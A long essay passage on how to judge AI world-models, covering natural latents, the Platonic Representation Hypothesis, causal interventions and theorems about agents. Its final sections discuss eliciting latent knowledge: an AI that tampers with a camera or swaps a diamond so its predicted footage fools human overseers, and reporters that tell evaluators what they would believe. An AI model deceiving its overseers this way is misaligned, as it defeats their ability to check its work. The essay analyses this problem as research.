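The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol has a coin and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The median satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the second batch almost always reveals the first batch's median, but not when the coin is nearly fair. Averaged over all biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

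A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up 6% of the range, and for these the median is about as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. Multiplying 6% by one bit gives 0.06 bits.

The theorem limits the translation error to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who models the coin by its bias can therefore nearly always say what Carol's median will be, but nobody can recover the bias from the median. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, but a person who knows only that heads came up more often can't predict this. The median therefore fails mediation, so it is not a natural latent.

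### Translating between Switch and Copy

In the Switch model, the position of the hidden switch is a natural latent for the two lamps. Once the position is known, neither lamp gives any more information about the other (mediation). The position can also be worked out from either lamp alone. The Copy model has no hidden variable, but the state of lamp 1 satisfies mediation there, so the theorem guarantees a translation.

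| Switch | Copy | Reversed-switch |
|---|---|---|
| The switch is up | Lamp 1 is on | The switch is down |
| The switch is down | Lamp 1 is off | The switch is up |

This translation preserves when each state occurs but not what causes it. In Switch, lamp 1 comes on because the switch is up. If we replace "the switch is up" with "lamp 1 is on", we get the claim that lamp 1 comes on because lamp 1 is on, which is not part of Copy. The models still differ on whether the room contains a switch and whether lamp 1 affects lamp 2, so a judge who has translated one into the other still doesn't know which is true.

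In a similar case from science, a caloric theorist and a modern physicist could both use temperature to explain why a thermometer reading at one end of a bath predicts the reading at the other. Each could translate the other's temperatures without error, but they would still disagree about whether heat is a fluid.

Some models that predict equally well can't be translated even to this extent. Suppose each lamp independently fails to match the switch in 10% of minutes. Both lamps are then on with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, both are off with the same probability, and they differ with probability 0.18. A version of Copy in which lamp 2 matches lamp 1 82% of the time gives the same probabilities. But someone who knows only the state of lamp 1 can name the position of the switch with just 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty. Redundancy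 therefore fails and the guarantee no longer applies, so the answer to Levine's question is that equal predictions are not enough.

A different choice of observables can restore the guarantee. If the switch stays in one position for an hour, the majority of a lamp's sixty readings will almost certainly reveal it, so the position is very nearly a natural latent for the two hourly records. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping, such as treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, because their error bound grows with the number of observables. But Alice and Bob then have to agree on how to divide up what they observe. They could estimate a gas's temperature from a thimbleful, for example, but not from a single molecule.

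### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The theorem doesn't establish how often minds or networks use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell expect them to do so often. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest that satisfies redundancy, which suits a system that must not depend on any single input. They add that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have narrowed down what a new word could refer to.

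They also cite a well-known claim from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks supposedly recover more and more of the world that casts them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), work on the paper began in early 2023, when it was increasingly clear that larger networks trained on more data performed better, but not why.

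The main experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, a vision network picked the ten most similar images, and a language model picked the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average fraction of items the two lists shared. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The best pairs scored 0.16, and language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks also resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

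They propose several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove that convergence would occur in an idealised world. Suppose that training teaches a network to recognise which observations tend to occur close together in time. For some networks of this kind, the similarity between the internal states for observations *a* and *b* ends up, apart from a constant, as

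log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the similarity is log₂ 8 = 3. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures occur together as often as the sentences do, so a vision network and a language model both arrive at 3.

The paper acknowledges that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. The formula is also limited for judging world-models because it gives the same value if we exchange *a* and *b*. Two networks could therefore agree on every similarity even if one had causes and effects the wrong way round.

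### How the evidence has held up

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity give large networks inflated scores. Networks with more numbers in each layer can look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to remove any real relationship, measured how high the scores still went, and counted only what exceeded that level.

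They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall arrangement of items, but stayed near 0.85 on the ten-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them, and named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

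However, the neighbours may not be very close. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may simply be the only other car, so two networks can agree because the collection has no closer match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The nearest match might then be a car in the same pose for a vision network, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more.

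When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the score for images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of network therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them somewhat differently. More detailed captions improved the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The team also tested 55 language models and found that the trend in the original paper did not continue. Newer models scored higher than older ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge but did not resemble vision networks any more closely.

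In November 2026 Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to Wikipedia's captions, which are short and noisy. The correlation between 21 language models' scores on a general-knowledge test and their similarity to a vision network was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the researchers had the detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with similarity to the vision network.

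With detailed captions, the neighbour score for images and text exceeded 0.3, although two networks of the same kind still scored higher, at about 0.5. These results came from 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they concern the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues already accept. I think this agreement is real, but that the original claim that models converge on a single representation has little support so far.

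Almost all of this work uses still images and captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have barely studied whether convergence also occurs in networks that predict how actions change an environment, which is where a shared model of causes would matter most.

### Structure that survives a change of theory

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth. The evidence fits structural realism better, because different networks represent some relations between items similarly, but not everything about the items.

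The philosopher John Worrall revived structural realism in 1989 as a way to accept both the no-miracles argument and the historical objection to it. Worrall's main example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of light. In the 1820s Fresnel derived how much light a surface reflects by treating light as vibrations in an ether. For light that falls straight onto glass with a refractive index of 1.5, the formula gives

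((1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1))² = 0.04,

so the surface reflects 4% of the light. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as an electromagnetic wave, and physicists eventually gave up the ether. But Fresnel's equations follow from Maxwell's theory too, and physicists still use them. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

Natural latents make part of this idea more precise. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want their concepts to outlast their theories should look for natural latents. If a later theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and fully explains how they are related, its latents must determine the old theory's natural latents. Scientists can check for natural latents before a theory is replaced, whereas Worrall could identify the surviving structure only after physicists had abandoned the ether.

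However, a structural realist has to say what counts as structure. If it includes only how often the lamps are on together, Switch and Copy have the same structure, and a judge can accept that structure without taking a view on the switch. If it also includes causes, the two differ, because Switch has an arrow from the switch to each lamp and Copy has one from lamp 1 to lamp 2. Under Newman's objection, structure in the narrower sense also risks being almost empty. The neighbour scores avoid the worst of that objection because researchers decide in advance how to measure similarity, but they compare networks with each other, not with the world.

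### From agreement to truth

Agreement between networks can be evidence of truth, just as agreement between witnesses can. Suppose two networks each answer yes-or-no questions about the world correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64/68). But if they learned all their mistakes from the same texts, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. A judge needs to know how independent the mistakes are, and counting how often the networks agree doesn't reveal this.

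A shared bias towards simple solutions can have the same effect as shared texts. Huh and colleagues note that such a bias would lead networks towards the truth if the laws of nature are simple. But Copy is arguably simpler than Switch, since it has two objects instead of three. If the room contains a switch, a thousand networks with the same bias might still all end up with Copy. Researchers can also cause agreement directly, as Fu and colleagues did by training all their networks to output the same acceleration.

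It may be unclear what the networks agree about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish two versions of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest version holds that networks converge on similar statistics of whatever produces their data, and the stronger one that they recover the structure of reality. They argue that similarity scores can't support the stronger version, because the scores don't determine what an internal state stands for. As with the camera that registered headlights as the lamps, finding the same state in a second network doesn't settle what either state stands for. They recommend studying how a network uses each state when it performs a task.

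The lamp example shows how large this gap can be. A network that worked like Switch and one that worked like Copy would agree perfectly about which minutes were alike, sorting them into the same two groups, even though at least one of the networks would be wrong about the room.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation of why networks resemble each other and the human brain. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet light but not red. On this hypothesis, a system's senses, goals, resources and surroundings shape its representations, and two systems have similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap.

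Current networks share a very human Umwelt, because people take the photographs, write the texts, name the categories and choose the tasks. People also design many networks with features borrowed from the brain. Huh and colleagues themselves mention a similar worry, that researchers who want AI to reason like people may be pushing it towards human-like representations.

Human instruments and human scale narrow the data further. Ordinary cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and most microphones are built for the range of human hearing. Most objects in the resulting data are larger than atoms and smaller than galaxies. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems might learn concepts that have no counterpart in a network trained on photographs. Adding those simulations to the photographs would broaden the data, but people would still have chosen what to simulate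 and how.

All this data may also not fit into one set of concepts. Physicists describe light as rays when they design a simple lens and as waves when they explain interference. They speak of the temperature of both gases and radiation, although the two consist of very different things. A powerful network could likewise use different sets of concepts at different scales.

Bosch and colleagues' main evidence is that representations differ in systematic ways. They argue that departures from a single best representation would look like random errors. Mantis shrimp, for example, have sixteen types of light receptor, bats and dolphins navigate by echoes, and many vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. These differences often suit the way an animal lives or the task a network has to do.

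This is a good argument against a single best representation, but a weaker one against correspondence. A bee and a person can have different but accurate pictures of the same flower, just as a street map and a geological map of the same city can both be accurate. The content that models share can also be true even if it comes from people. People take many photographs of cars because there are many cars, so a network that learns about cars from photographs learns something about the world.

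### An experiment to separate them

Bosch and colleagues propose comparing networks whose data, designs and goals differ much more than they do now. If all capable systems converge, these differences should matter less as networks grow. If constraints explain the similarity, the networks should form separate clusters, each containing networks with similar constraints.

Koepke and colleagues' results already look somewhat like clusters. Language models agreed closely with each other on the fine arrangement of items within a category, and so did vision networks. Within categories, agreement between the two groups was 77% to 85% of the level among vision networks, and across the whole collection it was only 51% to 58%. The gap is hard to dismiss as random error because each group is so consistent. Huh and colleagues could still reply that captions leave out information that pictures contain,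 since they expect two networks to align only as far as their inputs share information.

A fairer test would give both groups the same information in different forms. Researchers could write a simulated world and let robots with different habits decide what to record. One group of networks would receive pictures and the other echoes, each detailed enough to determine the world's full state. Researchers would then train larger and larger networks and compare which items each network places close together in a very large collection. If agreement between the groups became as strong as agreement within them, shared human data could not be the reason. If it levelled off well below that, the Umwelt hypothesis would be the better explanation.

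Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, and attribute these to overlapping constraints as well. Unless they say beforehand which constraints they expect to matter, they could explain any result this way.

More kinds of data can help a judge even if networks never fully converge. A microphone next to the sealed box behind the lamps might record a click each time the lamps changed. Switch could explain the click easily, while Copy would need an extra part. Huh and colleagues are right that a wider range of tasks rules out more models. But the click itself would be the evidence against Copy, so one network trained on the sound would be a better guide to the room than a thousand that agreed after training only on the lamps.

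## What intervention adds to prediction

A judge without a microphone can still turn lamp 1 on by hand. Suppose a button does this, overriding whatever normally controls the lamp and directly affecting nothing else. In the Copy model, lamp 2 will come on as well, but in the Switch model it still follows the hidden switch, so it will be on only half the time. The table adds two other interventions.

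| What the judge does | Switch | Copy | Reversed-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces lamp 1 on | Lamp 2 is on with probability 1/2 | Lamp 2 is on | Lamp 2 is on with probability 1/2 |
| Forces lamp 2 on | Lamp 1 is on with probability 1/2 | Lamp 1 is on with probability 1/2 | Lamp 1 is on with probability 1/2 |
| Opens the box and sets the switch up | Both lamps are on | There is no switch | Both lamps are off |

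A few minutes with the button would probably separate Switch from Copy, which years of watching could not do. If lamp 2 stays off even once while the judge holds lamp 1 on, Copy is wrong. If lamp 2 comes on ten times out of ten, the odds shift towards Copy by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

But the judge has to choose the right intervention. Forcing lamp 2 on doesn't distinguish the three models, because they all give lamp 1 the same chance of being on. No experiment on the lamps can distinguish Switch from Reversed-switch. That would take access to the switch itself, and if "up" is only a label for one of its positions, the two models don't differ at all.

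### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. P(lamp 2 on | lamp 1 on) is the probability that lamp 2 is on when an observer sees that lamp 1 is on. P(lamp 2 on | do(lamp 1 on)) is the probability that lamp 2 is on when someone has forced lamp 1 on. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but making smoke with a machine need not.

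A causal model breaks the probability of a whole situation into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes. For Switch, the product is

P(switch) × P(lamp 1 | switch) × P(lamp 2 | switch).

Forcing lamp 1 on deletes the middle factor, because the switch no longer determines lamp 1. Lamp 2 still depends on the switch and is on with probability 1/2. For Copy, the product is P(lamp 1) × P(lamp 2 | lamp 1). Forcing lamp 1 on deletes the first factor and leaves the second, so lamp 2 is certain to be on.

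Observations alone generally can't determine which product is right. For any two variables,

P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y),

so data that fit "X causes Y" fit "Y causes X" equally well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a general theorem that observational data are almost always insufficient to identify every causal relation. Extra assumptions about how causes work can sometimes settle the matter, but then the judge needs a reason to believe the assumptions.

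A network trained on text has an advantage here over one trained on lamp readings, because some of the text reports experiments. Robots can run their own experiments. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) argues that a world-model trained only to make plausible predictions can merge futures that look alike but depend on different actions. In one of its tasks, a robot arm pushes an object that may be hidden from the camera, so a push that hits the object and one that misses can produce the same image. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) requires a good model to recover the full state of the environment from observations and to track how that state changes under actions.

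### Agents that cope with interventions

Richens and Everitt asked whether an agent could make good decisions under many interventions without learning what causes what. In their setting, an agent makes a single decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Researchers intervene on the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value or flipping it, and tell the agent what they changed. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent always makes the best decision, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the model recovered from its decisions is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

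Levine illustrates the method with two treatments and a hidden condition that determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures some unknown share *a* of patients who have the condition and nobody else, while treatment B cures 60% of those without it and nobody else. Researchers give the condition to a proportion α of (simulated) patients and gradually raise α. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, the two treatments must be equally good there:

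0.4*a* = 0.6 × 0.6, so *a* = 0.9.

The agent's choices therefore reveal that treatment A cures 90% of patients with the condition, although nobody asked the agent about this.

The same method works on the lamps. Researchers could tell an agent that they have forced lamp 1 on, then let it choose between a prize if lamp 2 is on and a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability 3/4. The agent should bet on the lamp if Copy is right and take the ticket if Switch is right.

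The theorem covers almost all environments, except those where effects cancel out exactly. It assumes the researchers know how the agent's decisions are scored. The original proof also required that the decision not change the parts of the environment that affect the score, so it did not apply to most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed this restriction.

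The result applies to latent variables in one sense, because the agent need not observe everything in the environment. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some hidden diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the diseases and symptoms affect each other. But the theorem also requires the agent to cope with interventions on the hidden variables. If an agent is told "someone has set the switch up" and bets correctly on lamp 1, its bet shows whether Switch or Reversed-switch is right. A judge can set this test only if they have already thought of a switch.

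### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* proves a companion result about agents that pursue goals in several steps, again using either-or choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 35% of pushes and then swings shut. Researchers let the robot choose between two goals: raise its left arm and then open the door at most six times in 20 pushes, or raise its right arm and then open it more than six times. The second goal is more likely to succeed (58%), so a competent robot raises its right arm. If they change six to seven in both goals, the first becomes more likely (60%), and the robot raises its left arm. From this switch, the researchers can infer that the door opens on about a third of pushes.

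Longer goals give more precise estimates. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to *n* steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.1 when goals have 51 steps and 0.01 when they have 5,001. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many steps. For an agent that succeeds a quarter as often as the best possible one, the bound is only twice as large. However, with 51 steps, the estimate for an event of probability 0.001 could be off by about 0.006, so an agent can do well on such goals even if its world-model is very inaccurate about rare events.

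In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at roughly the predicted rate. However, the paper also proves that an agent whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after its first action can perform perfectly without containing any information about the transition probabilities.

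The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, so it leaves open what an agent must learn about latent variables. The transition probabilities usually don't show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, so an agent that can only watch the lamps could predict them perfectly without knowing whether lamp 1 controls lamp 2. If one of the agent's actions is to force lamp 1 on, it has to learn what lamp 2 will do then.

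*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't observe the whole state. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, provided the agent succeeds more than half as often as the best possible one. This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. In the lamp example, an agent might have to choose between the goals "the switch lands up at most six times" and "the switch lands up more than six times". To choose well, it would need to know how often the switch lands up, even though it could achieve its goal without ever finding out that it had.

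Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer only to observations. If all states look the same, the best way to act doesn't depend on how one state leads to another, so a judge can't learn about these transitions from the agent's choices. I think this is the most important limit for judging world-models. The theorems guarantee recovery only of hidden variables that the judge can already name in a goal or an intervention.

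### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

To use these theorems, a judge must confirm that an agent does nearly as well as possible, which requires some idea of what is possible and so of how the environment works. *General agents contain world models* suggests assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether it is right or wrong. This is closer to what a judge wants, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently.

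The judge must also know the agent's goal because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and model. For instance, an agent that keeps forcing lamp 1 on may have the Copy model and want light from lamp 2, or it may have the Switch model and want light only from lamp 1.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour in a new setting. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients' recovery and blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients on a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The AI could contain either of two models that agree about ordinary patients.

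| | Recovery with treatment A | Recovery with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B for the new patients if it contains the first model and A if it contains the second, and nothing in its past behaviour shows which. Its data include the effects of intervening on the treatment, but not of intervening on blood pressure. The judge who forces only lamp 2 on has the same problem.

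Past behaviour does narrow the possibilities. 40% of ordinary patients already have the blood pressure that the second drug imposes, and all of them would recover on B. The cure rate that the AI expects for B among the new patients must therefore be between 40% and 100%. For A, the range is 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the judge can't rule out either choice. If 95% of patients already had that blood pressure, each range would be only five percentage points wide, and the judge could often predict the choice. But if the judge and the AI know only that blood pressure will change in some unspecified way, Bellot and colleagues prove that the judge can never use past behaviour to rule out a choice.

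Some causal questions remain open even after a perfect experiment. Suppose half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might save half the patients and harm the other half. Pearl uses the term "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened to a particular patient. He ranks them above questions about interventions, which he ranks above questions about correlations. Evidence from a lower level generally can't settle a question from a higher one.

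### Interventions inside a network

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's ranking to claims about how networks work. Suppose a language model refuses some harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the model's internal activity, the two are correlated. If researchers change the activity and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the activity affects refusals, at least on the prompts they tested. Whether a different internal state would have prevented one particular harmful answer is a further, counterfactual question.

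A linear probe could identify parts of speech from the activity of BERT, an early language model, with over 97% accuracy. That accuracy alone doesn't show that BERT used the information. When researchers removed various properties from BERT's activity, the damage to its word predictions was not correlated with how accurately probes could read those properties.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable experiments. The figure depends on how strongly one reads words such as "encodes".

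I think a claim about a network's mechanism needs evidence from interventions, though such evidence may not be enough. If replacing the activity in one part of a network changes the network's behaviour, that part can influence the behaviour, but other parts may be able to produce the same behaviour without it. Researchers who call that part "the mechanism" still have to rule out this possibility.

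An intervention on a network also tests only the network. It can show that the network works like Copy, but to find out whether Copy is true of the room, someone has to force lamp 1 on.

### Mechanisms or more predictions?

Realists see the forced lamp as a test of mechanism. Switch and Copy made the same predictions about everything anyone had observed, and the experiment distinguished them because they describe different connections behind the readings. On this view, the judge has learned something about how the room works, not only what to expect from it.

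Empiricists can accept the experiment but reject this description of it. "Lamp 2 comes on when someone forces lamp 1 on" is a prediction about observables, and the judge can score it in bits like any other. On this view, intervention adds to the predictions a good model must get right, but the standard remains evidential. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* fits this reading fairly well. It says a useful world-model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, but denies that the aim is to reproduce the world exhaustively.

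An example from Joshi and colleagues shows where the two readings differ. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Joshi and colleagues treat two descriptions as equivalent, for an investigator's purposes, if they agree about every interaction available to that investigator. Before anyone had a magnet, a description that mistook which filing was magnetised would therefore have been equivalent to the correct one. A realist would say this description was already false. An empiricist can reach the same verdict by counting interactions that nobody could yet carry out, but must then explain, as with unseen rain over an empty ocean, what determines how those interactions would have turned out.

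I think empiricists are right about how the judge uses the result, because a predictive standard allows everything the judge does with it. Realists and empiricists still disagree about models that even intervention can't separate. Suppose the judge forces each lamp on and off many times and finds that neither affects the other. Copy is then wrong, but a radio signal that controls both lamps would explain the results as well as a switch would. A realist holds that the judge still doesn't know which one the room contains. A constructive empiricist would agree about the switch, because anyone who opened the box could see it, but would see no need to believe in the radio waves.

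## Getting an AI to report what its own model holds true

A judge who can't open the sealed box behind the two lamps could ask an AI what is in it. The AI may have learned from thousands of similar rooms, or from sensor data the judge can't interpret, so its model of the box may be much better than the judge's. But its answer helps only if it reports what that model implies. An AI that says what the judge already expects will sound just as convincing, and the judge has no way to check.

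### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and devices too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

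Some of those plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People who watch the predicted video will see a diamond on its pedestal and approve the plan. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to predict what the camera would show afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are confident about what happened. Two very different reporters would answer these cases correctly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's state into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault or in a robber's bag. A "human simulator"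 works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give the same answers in every case people can judge correctly, so they have the same loss in training. They differ when a plan makes the camera footage misleading in a way no person would notice. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

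### Honesty and truthfulness

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. Its main example is an AI that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about temperature. They have no measurements of sunshine, which makes it a latent variable for them. The AI may be able to infer sunshine from the other readings, but the developers can't make a reward depend directly on whether the sun shone.

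A variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who calculated its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Two parties can also receive the same data but differ in what they can infer from it. A drone's operator may have the same laser scans as the drone's AI but be unable to make out shapes in them.

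An answer is truthful if it matches the environment, so "sunny" is truthful if the sun is shining. It is honest if it is the AI's own best guess. If P_A is the probability that the AI's model assigns and *o* is what the AI has observed, then the answer *y* to a question about Y is honest when

P_A(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(Y = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′.

This definition is fairly lenient. An AI whose model assigns a probability of 40% to sun, 35% to rain and 25% to fog counts as honest if it says "The sun is shining", although most people would want it to mention the uncertainty. Friedl and colleagues note that someone who asks for a probability rather than a best guess needs a different definition.

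An example with two football referees shows how an honest answer can be false. One referee relies on assistants who judge offside correctly 99% of the time. When the assistants are wrong, the referee honestly repeats their mistake, and nobody in that position could do better. The other referee has assistants who are always right but wrongly believes that they take bribes, and so ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal. That call is also honest, but the error comes from the referee's model, not from the information available.

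Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the AI's observations settle the answer and the AI is capable enough to use them. For instance, if it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it should stop answering "no wind" and infer the wind from the other readings. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions under many interventions has a nearly correct causal model. If the observations settle the answer, the correct model gives the true answer probability 1. As the agent's decisions improve, the probability its own model gives that answer approaches 1. Once the agent is capable enough for this probability to stay above 1/2, the true answer is its best guess, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

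The requirement about observations is hard to meet, because temperature, rainfall and wind are rarely enough to tell whether the sun shone. Even an AI with a perfect model would therefore sometimes give an honest answer that is wrong.

### Perfect feedback is not enough

If developers could reward true answers about sunshine, an AI would expect more reward for answering honestly, even if it were often unsure. An AI that thinks sunshine is 70% likely expects to be right 70% of the time if it says "sunny" and 30% of the time if it says "not sunny". The logarithmic score encourages honest forecasts for a similar reason. Both methods require somebody to find out what happened, but in the sunshine case the developers can only reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess.

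Random mistakes by the evaluator do little harm. If the evaluator gets 10% of the marks wrong at random, an AI that knows the weather still earns 90% of the marks by reporting it correctly. Predictable mistakes are much worse. Suppose the evaluator assumes that cold days are never sunny, but 5% of the training reports are about cold, sunny days. An AI that reports the sunshine correctly earns 95% of the marks, while one that predicts the evaluator's opinion and reports that instead earns all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest.

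Their impossibility theorem concerns the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It makes three assumptions:

1. The reward depends on whether the AI's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator's best guess is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one other situation.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that earn the highest possible reward in training. This means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

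Under these assumptions, training may produce an AI that reports what the evaluator would think instead of what its own model implies.

The idea of the proof is to find two goals that fit the training data equally well. Suppose all the training reports come from summer, when the evaluator's assumption about cold days causes no errors.

| Weather report | In training? | AI's best guess | Evaluator's best guess |
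|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry | Yes | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cool and wet | Yes | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Freezing, dry and still | No | Sunny | Not sunny |

An agent that aims to give the most probable answer and an agent that aims to match the evaluator both earn full marks on any number of summer reports. Since the strategy does not favor either one, it may produce the second, which will answer "not sunny" on a bright winter day even though its own model implies that it is sunny.

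The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the third assumption. I think the theorem is useful mainly because it shows what a solution would have to change. Collecting more summer reports or checking them more carefully would not affect the result.

### Better evaluators

Developers could try to avoid the second assumption by extending the range of situations that evaluators judge correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people might think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer watching the video checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. Because the operator knows what happened and can label it correctly, a reporter that simulated this observer would score worse than a direct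 translator.

But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checked for all 100 weaknesses. It would score perfectly in training and still fail if the AI exploited a weakness that no person could think of. AI assistants could help people understand more, but then a reporter could simulate those better-informed people. People may also never understand as much as the AI does without an unreasonable amount of computation, since training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain why.

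These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, so a method they reject might still work most of the time. Extra cameras and better-informed evaluators would make undetected tampering harder but can't rule it out.

### Favouring honest generalisation

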